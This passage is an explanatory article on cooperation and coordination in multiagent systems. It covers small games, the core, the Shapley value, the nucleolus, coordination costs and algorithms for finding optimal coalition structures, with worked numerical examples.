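# Cooperation and coordination in multiagent systems: coalitions, binding agreements and group rationality

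## What is the difference between cooperation and coordination?

In a multiagent system, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's actions affect what the others can achieve. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Drivers on a road form a multiagent system, as do firms in a market, robots in a warehouse and AI programs that divide a job among themselves. Agents cooperate when they join in an arrangement from which each expects to gain, even if their goals differ. They coordinate when their actions fit together, roughly as if one agent had planned them all, whatever their motives.

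Cooperation can fail because an agent does better by backing out of an agreement, whereas coordination can fail even when nobody wants to back out, because the agents have chosen plans that do not match. Economists, computer scientists and political theorists who study multiagent systems often ask whether agents that can bind themselves to agreements form a group that behaves rationally, as a sensible single agent would. Answering that question requires distinguishing these two kinds of failure.

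### Three small games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. In the simplest games, two agents each pick one of two actions at the same time. Each then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. Payoffs need not represent money or selfish interests. If an agent cares about strangers, its payoffs already include their welfare.

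The distinction between cooperation and coordination relies mainly on two concepts, Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Many outcomes meet only one of these two conditions.

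In the table, the middle column gives the payoff of the agent that chose A, then the payoff of the agent that chose B.

| Game (action A / action B) | Both choose A | One chooses A, the other B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (left / right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

The driving game is a pure coordination game. Two drivers approach each other, and each must keep to one side of the road. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, and both are efficient. This is a common-payoff game, meaning the drivers always receive the same payoff, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. Their only problem is to pick the same side. If each tosses a coin, they crash half the time. This is also an equilibrium, because neither side is better against a driver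 who tosses a coin. A single word can solve the problem, since a driver who hears the other call "left" has every reason to believe it and go left.

In the stag hunt, a harder case, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but only the first is efficient. The hunters agree on which outcome is best, but each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, a hunter does better hunting stag only if they think the partner will do the same with probability above 3/4. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, give the general form for any number of players, in which a safe action gives the same payoff whatever the others do and a risky action gives a higher payoff the more players choose it. They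 compare several theories of which equilibrium rational players would reach, which suggests that the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine the answer.

Something similar happens when everyone would prefer a better social media platform but nobody wants to use it alone. *Coordination / Cooperation*, an entry by Ruby on the forum LessWrong, gives this as an example of hard coordination and driving on the same side of the road as an example of easy coordination.

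Agents fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other agent cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 3 and cooperating gives 2. If the other agent defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of its four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient.

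The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in what an agent gets by defecting against a partner who cooperates. A hunter's payoff falls from 4 to 3, while a prisoner's rises from 2 to 3. Assuring each agent that the other will cooperate can therefore solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner who is certain of the other's cooperation still gains by defecting. Promises to cooperate do not help either, since both prisoners gain by breaking them. A binding agreement would help, meaning one that the parties cannot profitably break because something other than their own choice, such as a court, enforces it.

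The prisoner's dilemma poses a problem of cooperation, and the driving game a problem of coordination. The stag hunt falls between them but is closer to the driving game, because in both games each player wins if the other does. Ruby mentions both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma as games in which people speak of cooperating, which suggests that they use the word loosely.

### Definitions from distributed AI

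Researchers in distributed AI, who build problem solvers out of several programs, needed a definition of coordination that an engineer could use. In *Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston (1991) first define coordination broadly as "the act of working together", then narrow this to managing the interdependencies between activities. They give it four components: goals, activities, actors who perform them, and dependencies among the activities, without which there is nothing to coordinate.

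*Co-ordination in software agent systems* (Nwana, Lee and Jennings, 1996) gives a toy example in which two agents must build a tower with block A on block B and block B on block C. One agent can put B on C and the other can put A on B, but the second agent has to wait until B is on C. If it doesn't wait, the tower comes out wrong, however willing both agents are to cooperate.

Under Malone and Crowston's narrow definition, a cook with several dishes on the stove is coordinating, even alone in the kitchen, because the dishes compete for burners and must be ready together. (Malone had earlier required more than one actor.) More important for groups, the goal need not belong to any of the actors. Two designers with opposed ideas about a product may each be trying to defeat the other, and an outsider can still judge their joint work by the quality of the final design. Buyers and sellers in a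 market can also be well coordinated without intending to be. Each pursues private gain, and economists have proved that under certain mathematical conditions the resulting allocation is Pareto-efficient.

Malone and Crowston's appendix lists eight earlier definitions of coordination, five of them from a single 1989 source. They range from "the operation of complex systems made up of components" to joint efforts toward goals that the actors have defined together.

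In 1988, Alan Bond and Les Gasser made a further distinction, between coordination and coherence. Williams quotes both definitions in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a lecture course at the University of Liverpool. Coherence is how well a multiagent system behaves as a unit, judged on some stated measure such as solution quality or resource use. Coordination is the degree to which the agents avoid extraneous activity, so perfectly coordinated agents never get in each other's way.

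Williams also gives an example that shows why the measure matters. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz devised a traffic law for robots that must move about a square grid without colliding. Robots move left on even rows and right on odd rows, and change rows only in certain columns near the edges. Robots that obey the law never collide, but it sends every robot on a long tour. On a grid with n squares to a side, a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a particular square, where a direct walk would take fewer than 2n. The system is flawless at avoiding collisions but poor on travel time, so a claim that a system is coherent is incomplete without the measure used to judge it.

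The field also relies on a distinction between benevolent and self-interested agents. Williams points out that when one owner builds the whole system, the owner can make the agents benevolent by designing each to help whenever another asks. When different people or organisations each send an agent to act for them, the agents are self-interested. Each furthers the interests it represents, possibly at the others' expense, though it is not necessarily hostile. On a Hebrew University page about the early research there, Jeffrey Rosenschein recalls coining the phrase "benevolent agents" for the older systems, whose designers had assumed that the agents shared a common interest. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) dropped this assumption and modelled agents with different goals that could make promises and strike deals.

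A protocol can rest on an unstated assumption of benevolence. In the contract net, a classic method for sharing out tasks, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. Although this resembles a market, Nwana and colleagues object that the agents are passive and benevolent, and that the protocol neither detects nor resolves conflicts between them. Even benevolent agents can have the drivers' problem, but self-interested agents can also have the prisoners' problem.

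### Three meanings of "cooperative"

The adjective causes more trouble than the noun, because neighbouring fields have given it incompatible meanings.

Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements before they play, according to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*. This usage follows John Harsanyi, who distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games by whether agreements are enforceable. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Harsanyi shared with Nash and Reinhard Selten, describes non-cooperative theory as the theory of situations where the parties cannot make such agreements. Even devoted friends are therefore in a non-cooperative game if they have no means of binding themselves. A game in which a reliable court would enforce the players' agreements is cooperative even if the players are bitter rivals or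 choose not to agree on anything.

In multiagent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, "cooperative" usually means that the agents share the reward. artint.info's *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook chapter, calls a system fully cooperative when all its agents have the same utility function, meaning that they rank and weight outcomes identically. No agent in such a system can gain at another's expense, so none is tempted to break an agreement and agreements don't need to be binding. A game theorist would call this a common-payoff game, in which the only difficulty is coordination. "Cooperative" in this sense therefore describes problems where the agents have no conflict of interest to overcome.

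In ordinary speech a cooperative person is a helpful one.

A case can be cooperative in one sense but not the others. Two firms that hate each other and keep separate profits are playing a cooperative game if they sign an enforceable contract to share a warehouse. Two robots that learn from one joint score but cannot exchange messages or sign agreements are cooperative only in the reinforcement-learning sense. When a passer-by helps a stranger with a heavy box, only the everyday sense clearly fits.

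*On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports a panel at a British workshop where three speakers defended three different definitions of cooperation. Franklin's was the widest. He saw a kind of cooperation in robots that gather pucks into piles, because they seem to an observer to work together, although each robot only drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and turns. For Doran, agents cooperate if their actions tend to achieve a shared goal that none could reach alone, or if those actions serve other agents' goals as well as their own. Norman required an intention to act together. By his definition, two people who paint the same house, each unaware of the other, are not cooperating, even though they share a purpose. Nor is a lorry driver who pulls over as a car comes up behind, if the driver is just taking the next exit.

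Norman's condition excludes paid services. Suppose an agent designing a computer network hires another to survey the site. Both benefit, but Norman does not count this as cooperation because the surveyor does not care about the network. That seems too strict, since much trade works this way. Defining cooperation by an arrangement from which each party expects to gain would include the surveyor and still exclude the pucks.

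### What follows from the confusion

Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, trace the shifting meanings of "cooperation" through the literature on multiagent systems and argue that the inconsistency is more than untidy vocabulary. One author calls agents cooperative because they share information or learned policies, another because they share a utility function. Game theorists say that a fixed rule "cooperates" in the prisoner's dilemma if it plays the action called "cooperate".

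Nandi and Eliott give examples of behaviour that could be read as either coordination or cooperation. Robots that harvest a field side by side look cooperative, but each may only be following a set path that avoids overlap, without adapting to the others. Self-driving cars at a four-way stop could follow fixed traffic rules or yield to one another as circumstances change. Nandi and Eliott suggest that two researchers could study the same test system and one would report coordination while the other reported cooperation.

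They sort the resulting errors into four categories, which they call the Misalignment Mosaic. Terminological inconsistency is the use of one word for different designs. Interpretive ambiguity arises when observers read the same behaviour differently. In concept-to-code decay, designers plan for cooperation but the finished program achieves only coordination. Morality as cooperation is named after a theory that moral rules grow out of cooperative behaviour. Most people consider cooperation morally good, so they may trust a system because its makers call it cooperative. An observer can therefore mistake coordination for cooperation, infer that the system has good character, and judge it by its label instead of its behaviour.

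Nandi and Eliott want researchers to define "cooperation" and "coordination" before they write code, build a common taxonomy, and design benchmarks that distinguish the two. They do not define the terms themselves. Their argument is conceptual. They ran no experiment and document no system that failed because its designers confused the words, so we can only guess how much harm the confusion does. Some of the studies they cite do support the argument. One found that the terms used for an algorithmic system can change how people judge it. Another, which used economic games to measure trust, generosity and coordination, suggested that people rely on a stranger's accent to coordinate rather than to cooperate, which at least shows that experimenters can distinguish the two.

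The modest version of their claim looks right, given how the word "cooperative" is used in reinforcement learning. There, it describes how a team of agents' reward is set up, which doesn't indicate how those agents would treat somebody whose welfare the reward leaves out.

### Either one without the other

Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, classify cooperation as coordination among agents who are not antagonists. By this definition, agents cannot cooperate without coordinating. Nwana and colleagues hold that agents sometimes do, and everyday cases seem to support this view.

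On the panel, Norman illustrated a system with both cooperation and coordination using two airlines, one flying between London and foreign cities, the other between London and the rest of Britain. They agree to sell joint journeys, such as Paris to Edinburgh, that neither could offer alone. Each expects to profit, and if the timetables connect in London, the system has both properties.

Suppose each airline tries to make the connection work by moving its own flight to suit the other's old timetable. The plane from Paris now lands just after the plane to Edinburgh has left. The agreement still holds and both airlines still want it, but the passengers miss their connection. More generally, Nwana and colleagues explain that agents need models of one another to cooperate successfully, and that if those models are wrong, even willing partners can produce incoherent behaviour.

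Agents can coordinate without cooperating. Nwana and colleagues observe that when you step aside for someone running toward you on a pavement, you coordinate your movements with the runner's, but the two of you have not undertaken anything together.

Two people who reach a narrow door at the same moment, each determined to go first, are neither cooperating nor coordinated. They have no arrangement, their actions clash, and neither gets through. Computer scientists call this deadlock, a state in which further action is impossible. In livelock, agents stay busy, for instance by passing a task back and forth, but make no progress. Nwana and colleagues accept that agents who do not cooperate may still end up coordinated by luck, but they think incoherence is more likely.

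### Four tests of a rational group

The word "rational" needs as much care as "cooperative" when applied to a group. The airlines with the missed connection made a sensible bargain but failed to carry it out. Two prisoners who both defect each act sensibly, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Four separate tests help distinguish such cases, and a group may pass some and fail others.

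A group is efficient if no feasible alternative would make one member better off and none worse off. It is stable if no member or subgroup could do better by leaving. Game theorists formalize stability with the core, which Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* describes as the set of divisions that no coalition can block. A group is consistent if its choices fit together as a single agent's would, so that it does not choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. It passes the test of execution if its members do what the group has decided.

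## How is a coalition's worth calculated and divided?

Cooperative game theory is the study of how much each group of agents could earn by acting together under binding agreements, and how the members will, or should, divide the proceeds. It focuses mainly on efficiency and stability. A coalition is any set of agents that act under a joint agreement, and the grand coalition contains every agent in the game.

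The theory starts from the characteristic function v, which assigns to every coalition S a number v(S), the total worth that S can secure for its members. A single total is enough only if utility is transferable, meaning that the agents have something like money, and a unit of it is worth as much to the agent who receives it as to the agent who gives it up. The members can then divide v(S) in any way through side payments, which are transfers between agents on agreed conditions. Without such a currency, a theorist has to list every combination of payoffs that S could arrange. Ray's lecture notes treat the single number as a special case of that list.

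### From a game to a number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, derived v(S) from an ordinary game as the highest total that S could guarantee itself. Each joint plan open to the members of S has a lowest total it could yield, whatever outsiders do, and v(S) is the highest of these minimums. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, objects that outsiders need not be so "bloodthirsty", but the rule gives each coalition a worth that doesn't depend on what outsiders intend.

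In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner alone is worth 1, because defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating may yield 0. Two prisoners together are worth 4, their highest possible total, which they get by both cooperating. In the stag hunt, a lone hunter can guarantee 3 by hunting hare. In the driving game, a lone driver who always keeps left may meet someone who keeps right and get 0. Tossing a coin to choose a side guarantees an average of 1/2, because the driver then matches the other half the time, whatever the other does.

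| Game | Worth of one agent | Worth of both together | Total gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Driving | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The characteristic function gives each pair the highest total payoff its members can reach together, as if nothing stood in the way. It therefore does not distinguish the prisoners, who need a binding agreement to reach that total, from the drivers, who need only a single word.

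### Three firms and one stable division

Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games* uses an example with three agents, A, B and C. Suppose they are delivery firms that could save money by merging their routes, and v is a coalition's savings in thousands of pounds a year. Alone, each firm saves nothing. A and B together save 90, A and C save 80, B and C save 70, and all three save 120.

This game is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much merged as apart:

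v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

Without a full merger, the firms can save at most 90, by having A and B join while C stays alone. The grand coalition saves 120, so it is efficient. The usual argument for superadditivity is that a merged coalition can always do whatever its parts did separately.

The firms have to divide the 120 so that no group of them would do better by leaving. A division is in the core if the payments add up to exactly the worth of the grand coalition and every smaller group receives at least what it could earn on its own. According to Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007), Francis Edgeworth described this idea for traders in 1881, calling it "final settlements", and Donald Gillies later rediscovered it for game theory. Airiau uses "group rationality" to mean only that every group S receives at least v(S), which is much narrower than the four tests of a rational group.

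Write a, b and c for what the firms receive. No pair wants to leave if

a + b ≥ 90, a + c ≥ 80 and b + c ≥ 70.

Each firm appears in two of these conditions, so adding all three gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 240, or a + b + c ≥ 120. The firms have only 120 to divide, so every condition must hold with equality. A and B together receive 90, which leaves 30 for C. Similarly, B receives 120 − 80 = 40 and A receives 120 − 70 = 50. The division (50, 40, 30) is therefore the only one in the core.

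Ray's lecture notes show that the core stays the same even if only credible threats to leave are counted. A threat by A and B to leave might not be credible, because their own agreement might not last if one of them could do better still. But if a smaller group could upset the breakaway coalition's division, that group would also have done better by leaving the original agreement, so a credible threat exists anyway.

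A better complaint about the core is that its stable divisions can be very harsh. In a standard example, some agents own one left glove each, others own one right glove each, and only a matching pair has any value, which is 1. With two left gloves and one right glove, the owner of the right glove gets the whole 1. If either left-glove owner received anything, the other two agents would share less than 1 and could earn 1 by leaving together. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right ones, the right-glove owners still get everything. Ray's lecture notes point out that the core gives everything to the scarcer side however large the two groups are, even when they are almost equal in number.

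### Paying agents what they contribute

Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide the proceeds in his doctoral thesis of 1953. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in random order, and that each receives what it adds to the worth of those already there. The Shapley value of an agent is the average of these contributions over all possible orders. Three firms can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
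|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

For n agents the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks agent i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of its members. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

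A theorem justifies taking this particular average. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in *The Shapley Value* that only one rule divides the full worth of the grand coalition while satisfying symmetry, the dummy player condition and additivity. Symmetry gives equal shares to agents who contribute equally to every coalition. Under the dummy player condition, an agent who adds nothing to any coalition beyond what it earns alone receives just that amount, which here would be nothing. Additivity requires that what an agent receives from two separate games combined equal the sum of what it receives from each.

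Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, prove a version of the theorem by breaking a game into simple pieces, and the same method shows why the firms' shares are the only possible ones. Suppose first that a coalition is worth 90 if it contains both A and B, and nothing otherwise. Symmetry and the dummy player condition then require that A and B get 45 each and C get nothing. A similar game for A and C, worth 80, gives them 40 each, and one for B and C, worth 70, gives them 35 each. The sum of these three games gives every pair the right worth, but it gives the grand coalition 240, which is 120 too much. A fourth game corrects this by assigning −120 to the grand coalition and nothing to any smaller one, so each firm's share of it is −40. By additivity, A receives 45 + 40 − 40 = 45, B receives 45 + 35 − 40 = 40, and C receives 40 + 35 − 40 = 35.

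This argument relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the conditions to defend as a principle of fairness. Symmetry and the dummy player condition reflect what most people would want from a fair division, while additivity is closer to a rule of consistent bookkeeping.

The Shapley value and the core conflict in this example. The Shapley value gives A and B 45 + 40 = 85, but they could save 90 without C, so they would leave. To keep them, C has to accept 30 instead of 35. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of what agents free to regroup will accept, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation that those who contribute more should receive more. No division of these savings is both stable and fair in the Shapley sense.

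The core and the Shapley value differ even more in the glove example. The owner of the single right glove adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each left-glove owner gets 1/6, whereas the core gives it nothing.

### More or less to share

The conflict depends on how much the third firm adds. Suppose that a full merger saves only 110. This is still more than the 90 saved under the alternative. But satisfying all three pairs would take at least 120, so the core is empty, which means that under any agreement some pair could do better by leaving.

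Suppose the firms settle on (45, 35, 30). A and B receive 80 between them, so they leave and divide the 90 they can save without C into 50 for A and 40 for B. C, left with nothing, offers A 52 of the 80 that those two could save, and A accepts. B, now alone, offers C 30 of their joint 70, which beats the 28 that C was getting. A can then win B back by offering 41 of their 90. These offers can continue indefinitely. At any point, all three firms could return to the full merger and be better off, but some pair would have a reason to break it up again.

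Superadditivity is therefore too weak to guarantee a stable division. The right condition is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, reached independently. Serrano offers a helpful way to read it. Imagine that agents divide their time among several coalitions, and let the weight δ(S), between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the year for which coalition S operates. The weights are balanced if, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions that include it add up to exactly 1. Everyone is then fully occupied. The core contains at least one division if and only if

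v(N) ≥ Σ δ(S) v(S) for every balanced set of weights,

where N is the grand coalition and the sum runs over the smaller coalitions. In words, no timetable of part-time coalitions may earn more than the grand coalition does.

For the three firms, the timetable that matters has each pair operating for half the year, so each firm spends six months with each of the other two. Together they save (90 + 80 + 70)/2 = 120. A full merger worth 120 just matches this total, and one worth 110 falls short. When three voters divide a prize of 1 by majority rule, any two of them can take it all, so the same timetable earns 3/2. The core of the voting game is empty because 3/2 is more than the 1 that all three can get together.

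There are infinitely many balanced timetables, but only a finite list of them needs checking, according to Ray's lecture notes. In a superadditive game with three agents, the half-year timetable is the only one on the list that could fail the check. Larger games are much harder. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, each of which needs its own v(S), and Airiau reports that even testing whether a given division lies in the core is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all large cases.

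When the core is empty, agents may settle for the least unstable division. The excess of a coalition S is the total its members would gain by leaving, which is v(S) minus what they now receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Exactly one such division exists whenever every agent can be given at least what it earns alone. If the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus, because the core consists of the divisions in which no excess is above zero. For a full merger worth 110, the nucleolus is roughly (46.7, 36.7, 26.7), and each pair would gain about 6.7 by leaving.

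| Worth of all three | Core | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | empty | 41.7, 36.7, 31.7 | 46.7, 36.7, 26.7 |
| 120 | only 50, 40, 30 | 45, 40, 35 | 50, 40, 30 |
| 150 | many divisions | 55, 50, 45 | 60, 50, 40 |
| 170 | more divisions | 61.7, 56.7, 51.7 | 66.7, 56.7, 46.7 |

If a full merger saves 150, the Shapley value is in the core. It is (55, 50, 45), which gives the pairs 105, 100 and 95, more than the 90, 80 and 70 that each pair could earn on its own. For these firms, the Shapley value is in the core whenever the full merger saves at least 127.5. If the merger saves at least 120 but less than 127.5, stable divisions exist, but the Shapley value is not one of them.

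### When fairness and stability agree

In a convex game, the Shapley value always lies in the core. A game is convex if an agent's contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. Ray's lecture notes give the example of a public good, such as a lighthouse, that every member of a coalition enjoys. Each newcomer is one more person who benefits from whatever the others have paid for.

Convexity is enough to make the Shapley value stable. Suppose the agents arrive in some order and each receives the worth it adds. If only the members of some group S had arrived, in the same order, each would have joined a subset of the agents it actually joined and, because the game is convex, would have added no more than it actually did. Those contributions add up to v(S), so the members of S already receive at least v(S) in total and have no reason to leave. This holds for every group and every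 order. The Shapley value averages these divisions over all orders, and an average of stable divisions is itself stable. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, describes the value more exactly as the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

*Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2009) shows that if the worth of a convex game is divided according to the Shapley value, no agent prefers any smaller coalition to the grand one. In the firms' original game, B does prefer a smaller coalition, because it receives 40 from the full merger but would receive 45 if it shared 90 equally with A.

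The firms' game is not convex when the full merger saves 120, because the firms partly replace one another. B adds 90 when it joins A, but only 40 when it joins A and C, who can already save 80 without it. In a convex game B would add at least 90 to A and C as well, so the full merger would have to save at least 170. The game is therefore not convex at 150 either, yet its Shapley value is stable there, so convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be stable.

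### What the worth of a coalition takes for granted

All these calculations start from the values v(S), and each v(S) is what the members of S can obtain if they act together perfectly. A and B save 90 only if they redraw their routes, combine their customer lists and get their vans to the same depot at the same hour. If one firm's vans arrive after the other's have left, they save less, even when both want the merger to work. Similarly, the characteristic function for the two airlines whose flights failed to connect would include the full profit from joint journeys, although no passenger could complete one.

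The driving game shows most clearly what cooperative game theory leaves out. Two drivers are worth 2 together, but if each tosses a coin to choose a side, they earn a total of only 1 on average. Coordination is therefore worth 1 to them, and by symmetry the theory gives each driver half of that. But it doesn't explain how the drivers come to choose the same side.

Even the definition of a coalition contains this assumption. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) defines one as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while dealing noncooperatively with everyone else. Agents who want to work together but cannot coordinate their actions are therefore either not a coalition in this sense or a coalition whose v(S) is too high. Of the four tests of a rational group, the core examines efficiency and stability but assumes execution, so a division in the core is not evidence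 that the members will carry out the plan that produces the value being divided.

Cooperative game theorists know this, and they have a good defence. Serrano observes that a full model of who can do what and when, and with what information, gives predictions that may change with small details. Cooperative theory leaves those details out and aims for conclusions that hold whatever they are. The firms' core depends on four numbers, and it would be the same if A, B and C were research groups or fishing boats. Ray and Vohra likewise set aside how groups enforce their agreements so that they can study how the groups form, because negotiation, they reason, raises problems of its own even when enforcement costs nothing.

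Theorists working on what Serrano calls the Nash program look for noncooperative games whose outcomes match the solutions of cooperative theory. In a game designed by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, any player may at any moment propose a coalition and a division of its worth. If all its members accept, the coalition leaves and the others carry on negotiating. Under certain conditions, including a nonempty core, the stationary equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core divisions. This explains how self-interested agents might agree on a division without an arbitrator. But the game still assumes that a coalition collects v(S) automatically when it leaves, so it doesn't explain how the members carry out the work that produces v(S).

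The defence holds for questions about bargaining among agents who already know how to work together, such as firms with established routines. It is weaker when some coalitions find it harder to coordinate than others, because the abstraction then changes the answer.

### Subtracting the cost of coordination

Aumann and Dreze write that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, and that it is natural to build such obstacles into v itself. The mathematics stays the same, but the results can change considerably.

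Suppose coordination costs the three firms 6 if they all merge, leaving them 114 of the original 120. The effect depends on what smaller coalitions would pay. The cost might be a flat 6 for any coalition, say for one dispatcher, or 2 per member, for training. It might also be 2 for every pair of firms that must stay in touch, so that two firms pay 2 and three firms, which form three pairs, pay 6.

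| Coordination cost | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per coalition | 84 | 74 | 64 | 114 | many divisions |
| 2 per member | 86 | 76 | 66 | 114 | only 48, 38, 28 |
| 2 per pair in touch | 88 | 78 | 68 | 114 | empty |

The full merger is worth 114 in every row and remains the most efficient arrangement, but the core changes because costs also affect what firms could earn by leaving. By the half-year timetable, the pairs could save 111 with a flat cost, 114 with a cost per member and 117 with a cost per pair. A cost per member takes 2 from each firm's share, so leaving it out of v does little harm. A cost that grows with the number of pairs makes large coalitions less stable, and in this example any such cost, however small, empties the core.

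Larger costs also destroy superadditivity. If keeping each pair of firms in touch costs 20, A and B save 70 after costs, while all three firms together save only 60. The argument that a merged coalition can always do what its parts did separately fails, because staying merged costs money. The grand coalition is no longer efficient, so the firms must now find the best way to split up.

The cost of setting up a new coalition can also hold an existing one together. Airiau describes the ε-core, a relaxed version of the core in which a group leaves only if it gains more than some amount ε, which can stand for this cost. At a worth of 110, the firms had no stable division. But if a breakaway pair had to spend 7 to set itself up, and the existing merger had no further costs, the nucleolus division would be stable, because no pair could gain more than about 6.7 by leaving.

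In all these cases, the theorist has to know the cost before the agents start to bargain. Aumann and Dreze give an example in which that may be impossible. Two independent farmers merge their farms and share the proceeds. They can divide the labour more efficiently, but each may work with less care and energy, so the merged farm may produce less than the two separate farms did. Its output plausibly depends on how they split the proceeds, since a farmer who keeps most of any extra harvest has more reason to work for it than one who keeps half. If so, the coalition's worth cannot be calculated before the farmers agree on their shares.

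## Which coalitions form, and do they serve the whole system best?

When coordination costs 20 for each pair of firms in contact, the three delivery firms save the most in total if A and B merge and C stays alone. But C earns nothing from this arrangement, so it has good reason to offer A or B a better deal than their merger gives them. The arrangement may therefore not last, even though it is best for the whole system.

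A partition, which computer scientists also call a coalition structure, puts each agent in exactly one coalition. The designer of a multiagent system wants the partition with the highest total worth, but the agents will settle only in a partition that none of them wants to leave. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* that a designer needs to find the best partition even when the agents are self-interested. Otherwise the designer cannot know which partition to encourage or how far the existing one falls short.

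### Finding the best partition

According to Sandholm, Larson and colleagues in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, researchers long neglected this search because they mostly studied superadditive games, where the grand coalition is always best. Smaller coalitions can be better because of coordination costs, as with the firms, or because the joint planning problem takes too long to solve.

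The total worth of a partition is the sum of v(S) over its coalitions, provided that a coalition's worth doesn't depend on how the other agents are grouped. Airiau gives an example where it does depend on this. A small company might survive against many small rivals, but its prospects change if some of them join forces. Each coalition then needs a separate worth for each partition it could belong to.

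Even without this complication, the number of partitions grows very quickly with the number of agents, because each added agent can join any existing coalition or start its own. Three agents can be partitioned in 5 ways, four in 15 and twenty in 51,724,158,235,372.

Dynamic programming avoids listing all the partitions by solving the problem for small groups first and reusing the answers. Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D. A and B together are worth 10, A and C are worth 8, as are B and D, and every other coalition is worth 0. Starting with the pairs, the method compares each group's own worth with the best total from splitting it in two, and records the higher number.

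| Group | Own worth | Best split in two | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B, D | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 (AB and C) | 10 |
| A, B, D | 0 | 10 (AB and D) | 10 |
| A, C, D | 0 | 8 (AC and D) | 8 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 8 (BD and C) | 8 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 16 (AC and BD) | 16 |

The last row gives the answer, which is to pair A with C and B with D. We don't need to check splits into three or more parts separately, because the recorded value of each part already accounts for splitting it further.

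In any such split, each agent is in one part, in the other part, or outside the group, so the work grows in proportion to 3ⁿ for n agents. For four agents, the method checks 25 splits, more than the 15 partitions an exhaustive search would check. For twenty agents, it checks about 1.7 billion splits, roughly 1/30,000 of the number of partitions.

*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that saves time by not working out how to split groups of certain sizes. With four agents, it can skip splitting groups of three, since splitting the whole set and then splitting pairs reaches every partition. The dynamic-programming step took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds, almost an hour, for 27. Each extra agent roughly triples the time, so at that rate 40 agents would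 take about 170 years. The full algorithm adds other kinds of search that often finish sooner, but in the worst case it takes as long as this step.

### Stopping the search early

Dynamic programming gives no answer until it finishes. A designer who can't wait that long would like to search only some of the partitions and know how bad the result could be.

Sandholm and colleagues found the smallest search that guarantees some fraction of the best possible total, assuming no coalition has a negative worth. For n agents, the search covers the grand coalition and every partition into exactly two coalitions, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions in all. Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these partitions, so the best total found is at least the worth of the most valuable coalition. The best partition contains at most n coalitions, none worth more than that one, so the search finds at least 1/n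 of the best possible total.

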